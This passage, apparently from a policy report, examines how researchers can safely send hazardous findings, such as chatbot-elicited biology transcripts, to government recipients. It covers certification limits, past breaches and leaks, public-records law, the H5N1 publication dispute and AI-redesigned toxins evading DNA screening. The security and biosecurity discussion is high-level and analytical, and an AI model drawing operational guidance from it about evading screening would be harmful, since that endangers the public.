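The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the assessment firms, told the department that self-assessment had already failed. It has an obvious interest in outside assessments, but it cited its own experience, in which its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the later outside ones. It also pointed out that security staff may not want to report problems that their managers could hold against them.

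Assessing every contractor would also take decades at the pace seen by August 2026. About 80,000 contractors need Level 2, according to Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. After more than a year of assessments, the Cyber AB had counted about 2,000 certificates, some 2.5% of that number, though the number of assessment firms was growing.

### Authorisation of a system

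*Authorisation* is an official's decision to accept a system's remaining risk and let it operate. US agencies make this decision under NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps:

1. Prepare. The agency names the people responsible and identifies its main risks.
2. Categorise. It rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high.
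3. Select. It chooses security controls from NIST's catalogue to match the rating.
4. Implement. It puts them in place.
5. Assess. Assessors test whether the controls work. For moderate and high systems they must be independent of the people who run the system, but they can work for the same agency.
6. Authorise. A senior official reads the security plan, the assessors' report and a list of unfixed weaknesses, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
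7. Monitor. The agency watches for changes and reports them to that official.

An authorised system can therefore have weaknesses the agency knows about. Under the framework, the official should consider risks to individuals and other organisations as well as to the agency. In principle these include risks to the four researchers, although nobody will ask them which risks they would accept.

| Procedure | Who pays | Who decides | How long it lasts |
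|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation (CMMC, Levels 1 and 2) | The contractor | The contractor | One year at Level 1, three at Level 2, with yearly affirmations |
| Product certification (FIPS 140-3) | The vendor | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Five years |
| Assessment of an organisation (CMMC Level 2) | The contractor | The assessment firm | Three years, with yearly affirmations |
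| Authorisation (Risk Management Framework) | The agency | A senior official of the agency | Until a date the official sets, often three years away, or for as long as monitoring satisfies the official |

Classified systems also need authorisation. An agency's own official authorises its classified networks, using stricter controls. For most defence contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides whether a site may hold classified material and whether its computers may process it. The intelligence community is responsible for rooms for sensitive compartmented information, and the Defense Intelligence Agency approves them for much of the Pentagon. The four researchers can't use the government database where cleared companies can look up each other's status.

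### The argument from accreditation

Officials and vendors often treat a system's approval as proof that a report sent through it will be safe. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The assessment covered the report's whole path.
2. The standard matches the adversary.
3. Nothing important has changed since the assessment.
4. The assessor was independent and competent.

If the team is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and its doubts are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A report may still arrive safely if one premise is false, but the approval is then no longer a good reason to expect safe arrival.

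### Did the assessment cover the whole path?

A FIPS certificate covers only the cryptographic module, not the application that uses it, the people who control the keys or the way they created them, according to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026). For example, the certificate for a module used by Go programs applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and gives no assurance about keys loaded from elsewhere. The blog also repeats a sales engineer's claim that over 90% of one vendor's customers for certified encryption hardware run it with the approved mode switched off. A certificate would not show which mode a customer uses.

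Chinese hackers exploited a gap of this kind in Microsoft's cloud in 2023. When a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, signed with a secret key, that the mail server accepts as proof of identity. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, so they could make their own tokens without anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with it open government and business mailboxes too.

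The hackers read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in 2024 that avoidable errors by Microsoft had made the theft possible and that the company still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft's cloud had been through the government's programme for authorising cloud services, and the board recommended special reviews of authorised services after serious incidents. If the four researchers had emailed unencrypted transcripts to one of those mailboxes, the hackers could have read them.

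### Does the standard match the adversary?

CMMC's levels are designed for different adversaries. GAO explains that the 24 additional requirements at Level 3 are meant to protect against *advanced persistent threats*, the skilled and patient attackers who often work for states. A Level 2 certificate therefore doesn't show that a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Similarly, a federal agency that expects a portal to receive routine complaints may rate the harm from a leak as low or moderate and choose its controls to match. When the biological transcripts arrive, that rating will be too low until someone notices and corrects it.

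A standard can also contain a weakness that benefits a particular adversary. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which software makes keys. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that anyone who had chosen its constants in a certain way could predict its output after seeing a short sample. In 2013 the press reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had apparently arranged such a back door, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Until then, a laboratory could pass a module that implemented the method as NIST specified. A finder outside the United States might need a channel that is secure against the NSA.

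Even the testing can introduce a flaw. In 2019 Yubico, which makes hardware keys for logging in, disclosed that the self-tests in its FIPS-certified models left predictable data in memory, which the devices then used in some of their first random values after start-up. Yubico's ordinary models didn't have the flaw.

Standards also take time to adapt to new adversaries. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) lists the NIST standards that a quantum computer would threaten and their replacements. But Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 validation records covered the new methods ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Most certified modules therefore still leave a report exposed to an adversary who records it now and decrypts it later with a quantum computer.

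### Has anything changed since?

A FIPS certificate applies to one exact version of a module, so a vendor that changes the code may have to go through validation again. A version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, came out with the new post-quantum methods in April 2025 but didn't receive its certificate until November 2026, about 19 months later. Hurst notes that vendors still had to build it into their products after that. In the meantime, agencies that had to use validated software couldn't use the stronger protection, even though ordinary browsers already offered it.

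Microsoft's failure in 2023 was partly due to a lapsed routine. The company used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, so the 2016 key still worked when the hackers used it. Reviewers would have missed this if they had read only the written procedure and not checked the age of the keys.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The Cyber AB says that after it passed its own assessment, any new device or cloud service could create an unmonitored way in, and staff had to keep up weekly log reviews and quarterly access checks. Continuous monitoring would suit a reporting portal better than a review every three years, but it requires staff to read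 the alerts.

### Was the assessor independent and competent?

Audits of defence contractors show that self-attestation can be far from the truth. GAO notes that the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements for controlled unclassified information (CUI). In 2021 a Massachusetts contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told it the next year that the correct score was −142. The company didn't correct the official record until 2023, after the government subpoenaed it, and it later paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

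Another contractor, ILC Dover, and a related company agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that they had lacked required security plans for much of 2018 to 2024 and had submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not identify a breach.

An outside assessor is more independent, but the contractor still chooses and pays it. A firm that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor, which is one reason the government checks the firms.

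Even independent experts can miss a flaw for years. In October 2017 researchers led by Matúš Nemec, with colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, published an attack called ROCA on chips made by Infineon, a German company. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. To find primes quickly, Infineon's software used only numbers of the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a known product of small primes, and k and a are secret. This pattern left so few possibilities that an attacker could work out the private key from the public one. By the researchers' estimate, a 2048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on a single processor core, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. A properly made key of that length is far out of reach. The pattern also showed in the public key, so attackers could quickly tell which keys were worth the expense.

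Laboratories had certified products with this software under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria, an international scheme. The flaw, ROCA, had existed since at least 2012, and Infineon said the certification process had not revealed it. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. If an official had generated her encryption key on one of these chips, anyone who had recorded the team's package could have paid to decrypt it. The assessors were qualified to check whether the chip followed the standard, but finding the flaw took original mathematics.

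### What certification still achieves

Defenders of certification reply that it lowers risk without removing it. The best evidence is that testing has caught flaws before anyone could exploit them. In the early 2000s, NIST surveyed 164 modules and reported that laboratories had found security flaws in 80. Even 808bits, a critic of the FIPS certificate, considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum for buyers.

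Contractors appear to value outside assessments. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 75% of those surveyed after the Pentagon's pause still saw value in Level 2 certification beyond winning contracts. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells such assessments, and contractors' opinions are weak evidence about actual break-ins. But the requirements include measures that stop common attacks, such as a second proof of identity at login. The four researchers should prefer a certified channel to an otherwise similar uncertified one, but they should not treat the certificate as a reason to send more detail.

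### Who checks the government?

Before a company can hold classified material, government officials examine its owners, managers, buildings and computers. Researchers who report a hazardous finding to a government agency have few ways to verify the agency's channel. They can check the lock symbol in their browser, compare the fingerprint of the agency's key and look up a FIPS certificate if the agency tells them the number. They can't inspect the server or find out how many people have accounts on it.

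The penalties are also unequal. ILC Dover settled over allegations about its paperwork and security controls, although no theft was reported. If an agency leaked the transcripts, the team would struggle to win compensation, and compensation wouldn't make the transcripts secret again.

Agencies have a good reason to withhold some of this information. A full assessment report lists a system's weaknesses, so publishing it would help attackers. The team needs much less than the full report and could get what it needs in several ways.

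Published audits already provide some verification. Federal law requires a yearly independent evaluation of each agency's information security, usually by its inspector general. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without a valid authorisation. The following year the office discovered that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The audit gave readers good reason not to trust the agency's systems with a dangerous file. But the hackers had already broken in when it was published, and most such audits cover a whole agency without assessing the one portal a finder wants to use.

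Auditors also need to be independent of the officials they criticise. The Pentagon's inspector general was able to publish findings against the defence secretary over his Signal messages. But in January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the board that had investigated Microsoft.

An agency could also disclose the standards behind its portal by publishing when the authorisation was granted and when it ends, the confidentiality rating, whether the assessors were external, and how long it keeps reports. None of this would help an attacker much. Agencies already publish privacy assessments for many systems that collect personal data, and these often describe who has access. A general assurance is less useful. The European AI Office, for example, promises "certified" encryption for its whistleblower tool,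 but a finder would need to know which part of the tool was certified and against which standard.

Independent testers could check a channel without relying on the agency's own account of it. In 2016 the Pentagon invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites, and more than 1,400 people registered. They found 138 flaws that the department accepted as valid and new. An agency could have its reporting portal tested the same way before opening it, then publish how many flaws were found and how quickly it fixed them. But outside testers see only what is reachable from the internet, so they would not discover that staff forward every report to a shared mailbox or that a contractor keeps a copy.

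The most useful thing an agency could publish is probably a plain description of where its authorised system ends and where reports go next. The four researchers could then tell which parts of the path they need to protect with their own encryption.

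## What recipients do with a report

An agency may keep the four researchers' transcripts for years after they upload them, however carefully they check its portal first. *Custody* is everything a recipient does with a report after receiving it. It covers where the recipient stores the report, which staff can open it, which other organisations receive it and how long the recipient keeps it. It also covers legal disclosure, when a law, a court or a legislature requires the recipient to hand the report over. The report can reach the wrong people in any of these ways, even if nobody intercepts it on its way to the recipient.

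### The chemical security intrusion of January 2024

CISA's security programme for chemical plants, which lapsed in 2023, collected the plants' submissions through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. A saboteur would have found them very useful. A plant's first survey listed its chemicals, their amounts and how it stored them. High-risk plants added their vulnerability assessments and security plans, which could describe fences, locks and alarms. The system also held personal details of people the plants wanted checked for terrorist ties.

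An intruder broke into a device that gave remote access to CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool and stayed from 23 to 26 January 2024. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a *webshell*, a hidden program for running commands on a machine remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January and took the system offline. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that CISA did not answer questions about who was responsible.

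CISA's investigators found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond the device or copied any data. The files were encrypted, and CISA said the intruder's kind of access would not have exposed the keys. If so, any copied files would have been unreadable. The companies' plans were probably safe, but CISA could not rule out unauthorised access, and it warned the companies that someone might have seen their surveys, assessments and plans. Skilled intruders remove their traces, so finding none does not prove that nothing was taken. In February 2024 CISA and its partners had warned that attackers could fool the break-in detection tools supplied by Ivanti, which made the device.

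CISA notified the companies in a letter dated 20 June, nearly five months after it discovered the intrusion (CISA, 2024). The Record had broken the story in March. The people who had been vetted were harder to reach because CISA had never collected their addresses, so it had to ask their employers to pass on the warning or supply contact details. GAO reports that the programme was continuously checking about 500,000 people when it ended.

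The letter covered submissions from June 2007 to July 2023. CISA had stopped collecting this information six months before the intrusion, but up to 16 years of it was still at risk. Moving the old files to a computer with no network connection would have protected them from this attack. Deleting them would have been harder, because federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives approves, and the administration still hoped that Congress would revive the programme. An official who promises the four researchers that she will delete their transcripts in a month may not have the authority to do so.

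### Microsoft's partners and the SharePoint attacks

Recipients often have good reasons to share a report. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes, so that those companies' customers are protected as soon as the flaws become public. The program had around 100 partners in 2025. At least 19 were Chinese, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025).

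In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a hacking contest in Berlin. He reported it responsibly and won $100,000. Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July, one day before Microsoft planned to release its fix and hours after some partners received the details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Attackers broke into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated whether a partner had leaked the details to them.

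The leak is still only suspected. A Microsoft spokesman told Bloomberg that August that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", but gave no findings from the investigation (reprinted in Claims Journal, 2025). The timing points towards the partners, but the contest had taken place seven weeks earlier, and attackers might also have found the flaw independently. Microsoft had voiced a similar suspicion about at least two Chinese partners in 2021, after attacks on its Exchange mail servers. In 2012, however, it found that a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, had broken its non-disclosure agreement, and removed it from the programme (*MAPP Update*, 2012).

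Microsoft changed the programme without waiting for proof. Since July 2025, partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government no longer get code that demonstrates a flaw. They get a general written description, and only when Microsoft releases the fix. Their customers lose some protection because the partners have less time and less detail to work with. The man who found the SharePoint flaw had no say in any of these decisions, although his report was the one at risk.

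### China's 48-hour rule

The condition about reporting to governments refers mainly to China. Under regulations that took effect in September 2021, companies doing business there must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, so the government usually learns of a flaw while attackers can still use it. Researchers may not publish code that demonstrates a flaw, and they may describe one before a fix exists only if they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

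Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where the reports go next:

1. The ministry must share them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with China's national computer emergency team.
2. The emergency team gives partner organisations access through its own database of flaws.
3. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a company that has worked for the Chinese military.

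The regulation requires the first step, and lists of partners support the other two. This is good evidence that intelligence officers can read the reports, but the evidence that they have used any of them in an attack is less direct. A 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future found that a different database, run by the Ministry of State Security, had published serious flaws late, in a pattern that suggested the ministry's hackers were using them first. Leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, mention a request to the Ministry of Public Security for flaws found at a domestic hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

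The rule may also help Chinese defenders. Cary and Del Rosso think security companies with access to the reports could detect attacks earlier, even before a fix exists. Yet less information seems to be reaching the public and the manufacturers. A Chinese database of flaws in industrial equipment published a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. At least one foreign company that reported flaws in its own products said it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in them.

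Other governments also keep some flaws for their spies. US officials follow a procedure to decide whether to disclose a flaw or exploit it, and Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes that procedure as generally favouring disclosure. The main difference from China is that American researchers have no general duty to give their findings to the government.

### Breach, leak and authorised use

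The intrusion at CISA was a *breach*, because an outsider got into where the recipient kept the reports. DPTech's disclosure was a *leak*, because the company violated the terms on which Microsoft had given it the information. If an intelligence officer in Beijing reads a report under the 2021 rule, the recipient is using the report as its own law allows, so this is neither a breach nor a leak, though it may be against the wishes of the person who found the flaw.

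A recipient can reduce the risk of a breach by encrypting stored reports, keeping them off networks and removing them when the work is done. None of this stops a leak by someone with legitimate access. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst with a valid clearance, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from the classified network SIPRNet and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department had made the cables available to a very large number of SIPRNet users, most of whom did not need most of them. Giving fewer people access and less detail works better against leaks, as does keeping a log of who opened which file.

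Authorised use is the hardest of these to prevent, because encryption, access logs and honest staff don't help. A finder can only agree on conditions before sending the report, or leave out whatever the recipient could misuse. For example, the four researchers might expect a biodefence agency to warn DNA companies, but it might instead ask a laboratory to carry out the chatbot's procedure to see whether it works. Officials could defend that as protective research, while the researchers might consider it more dangerous than not knowing.

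One set of rules can also require a disclosure that another forbids. A Chinese partner of Microsoft that passed on the SharePoint details to comply with Chinese law would have violated its contract with Microsoft. A finder who relies on a recipient's promise of secrecy should therefore ask which laws could override it.

### The EU's single reporting platform

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and *actively exploited vulnerabilities*, which are flaws that attackers are already using. Manufacturers report both through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

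A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited flaw or an incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. Each submission goes to ENISA and to one national response team, normally in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. That team forwards it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale. According to the European Commission, the first team may delay forwarding it in exceptional circumstances, on justified cybersecurity grounds. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes a further exception for a few especially sensitive cases, in which ENISA receives only an outline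 until the national team releases the rest.

ENISA must protect the platform with appropriate technical and organisational measures and tell the Commission and the national teams about any security incident affecting it. Markovic reports that users need more than a password to log in. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the protection of confidential information only in general terms, so a manufacturer can't learn from it who holds the encryption keys or how long reports stay on the system.

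In October 2023, long before the launch, more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter warning that the proposed law would create a running list of unpatched flaws, available to dozens of government bodies. They thought hackers would try to steal the list and governments might use it for spying. They wanted manufacturers to report flaws only after fixing them, and they called for a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack. Cary and Del Rosso made a similar argument against a shared US database of flaws and intrusions, adding that foreign intelligence services could use it to learn which of their operations defenders had noticed.

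Supporters of the law can point out that it collects little. Only flaws that attackers are already exploiting must be reported, so at least one attacker already knows about each of them. The 72-hour notification requires general information about the flaw and the attack, not working code. The delay rules also let a national team hold back the most dangerous reports. These are good answers to the fear that attackers will learn something new from the platform, though a flaw that one group has been using quietly would still be valuable to every other group. They don't address the fear of government spying, since the final law did not include the ban the critics wanted.

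The platform opened on the day the duties began. Its first months can't show whether the critics were right, because a spy who copied its contents would try to leave no sign.

A similar store of hazardous findings from biology or AI would carry more risk because its contents would stay dangerous for longer. Software companies took about nine days on average to fix a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019, according to figures that Cary and Del Rosso cite, and a stolen report loses much of its value once users install the fix. Weaknesses in human biology can't be fixed that quickly. A central archive of transcripts like the four researchers' would become more useful to a thief with every report it received.

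### Public-records requests, courts and legislatures

A recipient can also be legally required to release a report. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, which normally include files sent in by outsiders. The agency must release a requested record unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so it might black out the researchers' prompts but release their scores.

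Five of the exemptions could matter to a finder.

| Exemption | What it protects | Would it protect the transcripts? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Only if the agency could classify them, which is doubtful for private work |
| 3 | Information that another federal law specifically keeps secret | Yes if CISA accepted them as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, but no general law covers hazardous findings |
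| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information | More likely for a developer's report than for a non-profit's study |
| 6 | Personal privacy | It could protect the researchers' names but not the biology |
| 7 | Some law-enforcement records, including those that could endanger someone's life or safety | Possibly, if an agency compiled them while investigating a crime or preventing an attack |

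None of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act covers information simply because it is dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, a resident of Washington State asked for maps and data showing how far explosions at a local naval base would reach. The Navy refused because the maps could help someone attack the base. It relied on Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules and which courts had stretched for decades to protect sensitive material. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the exemption covered only matters such as hiring, pay and working conditions. The justices accepted that the Navy's safety concern was serious, but told the government to use classification or another exemption, or to ask Congress for a new one.

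Congress could write such an exemption for hazardous findings, as California has done in its public-records law for certain AI safety reports. Section 38 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act is broader. It lets an authority withhold information whose release would be likely to endanger anyone's health or safety, if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure.

Most of the US exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to, so a future official could release it. Marking a file as Controlled Unclassified Information doesn't exempt it from release. Agencies must generally warn companies before releasing their confidential commercial information and give them time to object. A non-profit may not qualify for this warning, but it can ask an agency to promise one.

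Courts don't have to follow the exemptions when they order someone to produce evidence. If the AI developer sued the team for breaking its terms of use, the developer's lawyers could demand copies of everything the team had sent to the government. A judge can seal documents and limit who reads them, as Judge Warren did with some of the technical filings in the *Progressive* case, but an official's promise of secrecy doesn't bind the judge.

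Congress has even more freedom. Agencies cannot use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, and committees can demand documents by subpoena. Agencies often negotiate for members to read sensitive files in a closed room. However, the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, aloud at a subcommittee meeting and placed most of the rest in its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that he could not be questioned in court about what he did there.

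A finder can avoid some of this exposure by not handing over a copy. If an official reads the transcripts on the team's laptop, the agency has no file for a hacker to steal or a journalist to request. The official's notes would still be government records, and the team could still receive a subpoena. This works for a first assessment, but specialists who want to test several hundred prompts will need the file.

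### Questions to ask before sending the details

The four researchers should ask an official these questions after their first notice and before they send anything dangerous. Written answers are best, ideally from someone with the authority to keep the promises.

1. Where will you store the report, and who holds the keys? "On an encrypted drive in my office safe" is a better answer than "on our secure portal", because the researchers can tell from it what a hacker would have to do.
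2. Which people can open it, and do you record each time someone does? A contractor who maintains the server counts as a person with access.
3. With whom may you share it, and will you ask us first? The team should ask separately about intelligence services, the military, foreign governments and the AI developer.
4. What may those recipients do with it? If the agency might repeat the procedure in a laboratory, the team should know before it sends the prompts.
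5. When will you delete it, and does the law allow you to? If the official must keep a record, she may be able to keep a short summary and return the transcripts unread, or ask to see them only on the team's laptop.
6. If someone requests the report under a public-records law, which exemption will you claim, and will you warn us before you release anything? An official who can't name an exemption probably hasn't asked her lawyers.
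7. If someone breaks in, how soon will you tell us, and how will you reach us? CISA took nearly five months and had no addresses for many of the people affected. A finder who uses a pseudonymous inbox should agree to check it at set times, and the agency should keep that contact somewhere other than the system that holds the report.

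## Sharing a finding with many recipients: the H5N1 papers and after

A finder can put questions like these to one official and judge the answers. But some findings have to reach hundreds of people, because laboratories, companies and health services in many countries provide the defences against them. In 2011 the US government tried to arrange this kind of sharing for two papers on bird flu, but gave up within a few months.

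### Two papers and a missing channel

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. It does not pass easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) studied the question in ferrets, whose flu infections resemble human ones in some respects. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each produced a modified virus that could travel through the air between ferrets in separate cages.

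Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*. In their report for the US Congress, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, Gottron and Shea (2013) note that NIH did not know how dangerous the results might be until the groups submitted their manuscripts.

The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. The Department of Health and Human Services had no authority over the journals, and it had already failed once to persuade a journal not to publish a sensitive paper. Classification would have shut out most of the foreign scientists who watch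 for new strains. So the department said, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that the government was working on a way to give secure access to people with a legitimate need for the details. Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers on that condition.

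Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario with colleagues and published the results in 2007. They concluded that the government would need a system for passing such information to a limited set of vetted users. Steinbruner says they told the board, and nothing came of it. The board's chair, Paul Keim, said that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job" and might fall to the health department. The department therefore had to design the system while two journals waited to use it.

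### The Geneva meeting

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva for two days. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under strict security, then discussed how a restricted version could work. The meeting's report lists what they could not settle:

1. What criteria would someone have to meet to get the details?
2. Which organisation would control access?
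3. How could it send the details securely?
4. Would the people who received them keep them confidential?

The group concluded that limiting access would pose "insurmountable practical problems". The main one was getting the details to varied groups around the world while keeping them secret. Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could probably fill the gaps. According to the report, a controlled channel might be worth building for later findings, but only after countries had agreed on security, access requirements, governance and liability. It was unclear, for example, who would be liable for the damage if a laboratory in one country leaked details that scientists in another had produced.

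International agreements made the problem harder. Since 2011, a WHO framework had linked countries' sharing of flu virus samples to their receiving benefits from research on them. Gottron and Shea point out that countries supplying samples might see restricted results as a breach of that agreement and stop sending them. US export rules could also get in the way. As the rules stood in 2013, research lost its exemption from export controls if the government required a security review before publication. A scientist might then need a licence just to explain certain pathogen work to a foreign colleague in the same building.

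Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said many people in the government had tried to find a way to get the details to the right readers but had met "all kinds of difficulties" (AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012)). The health department eventually decided this was infeasible for these two papers.

The meeting's conclusion should be treated with some caution, because most of the participants were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wanted to publish. The participants also thought that public health needed the results urgently, which ruled out anything slow to build. A new channel would also have started late. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers, and a new channel couldn't restrict those copies. The meeting is good evidence that a government can't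 improvise a worldwide restricted channel in a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that nobody could build one with several years and a budget. Gottron and Shea thought enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, since the government already vets the scientists who handle certain pathogens.

### Why the board changed its mind

At the end of March the board met again to review revised manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

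Most of the reasons it gave did not concern the channel. The researchers had explained their results more fully, and the majority now thought the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air. Unpublished data on the virus in nature suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. The members also heard a classified security briefing, which outsiders cannot assess. Finally, they worried that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

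The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper would still allow misuse in the near term. To them, his modified virus appeared as pathogenic as the strain it came from. Eighteen experts had read the same manuscript, questioned its author and heard the same briefing, yet they disagreed about whether publishing it was dangerous. Even with a perfectly secure channel, someone would have had to settle that disagreement first.

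The lack of a secure channel probably still influenced the outcome. Gottron and Shea report that doubts about limited distribution helped prompt the second review, and the board never explained how much weight it gave each of its reasons. Both sides agreed that the government needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need to know. The majority expected that results requiring it would emerge "in the very near future."

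*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature*'s editors then announced that they would not consider redacting key details from future papers or limiting access to selected recipients. Alberts, at *Science*, favoured an international system for giving access to readers with a need to know. The problem was still under discussion in 2017, when Imperiale and Relman, both members of the 2012 board, reviewed the choices in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*.

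### How leak risk grows with the number of holders

A simple calculation shows why the Geneva group worried about numbers. Suppose that *n* people hold a secret, and each has a probability *p* of leaking it during the years in which it stays dangerous. If they act independently, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses a *p* of 1%, which is an illustration and not an estimate of how often scientists leak.

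| Holders | Chance that everyone keeps the secret | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 22 (the number at the Geneva meeting) | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 86.6% |

To keep the total risk of a leak among 200 holders at 5%, each holder's chance of ever leaking would have to be about one in 3,900. No vetting procedure could show that a person was that reliable.

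The assumption of independence is doubtful. If all 200 people read the file on one server and can't copy it, the main danger is a break-in at that server. If the chance of a break-in is 1%, it is 1% whether the file has five readers or 200. Shared weaknesses like this make 86.6% too high.

People show interesting files to colleagues, which can raise the risk. If each of 50 approved holders shows the details to two others, 150 people have them, and the chance of a leak rises from 39.5% to about 78%. A leaker is also harder to identify among 200 people than among five, so members of the larger group may be a little less careful. An intelligence service will look for the laboratory with the worst security, so the average holder's reliability won't protect the finding.

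The four researchers can use the same calculation to decide who receives what. Suppose they want to warn 200 DNA companies and hospitals. If all 200 receive the prompts, the illustrative risk of a leak is 86.6%. If only five government specialists receive the prompts, and the companies and hospitals receive a warning with advice on what to look for, the risk of the prompts leaking falls to 4.9%. The warning will probably leak, so the team should write it on that assumption.

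### AI-designed toxins and the IBBIS system

*Science* tried a version of this approach in October 2025, when it published a study of how companies that make DNA to order screen out dangerous requests. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of toxins such as ricin. Some got past the companies' screening software. The team did this work on computers, so it did not show that the redesigned toxins would poison anyone.

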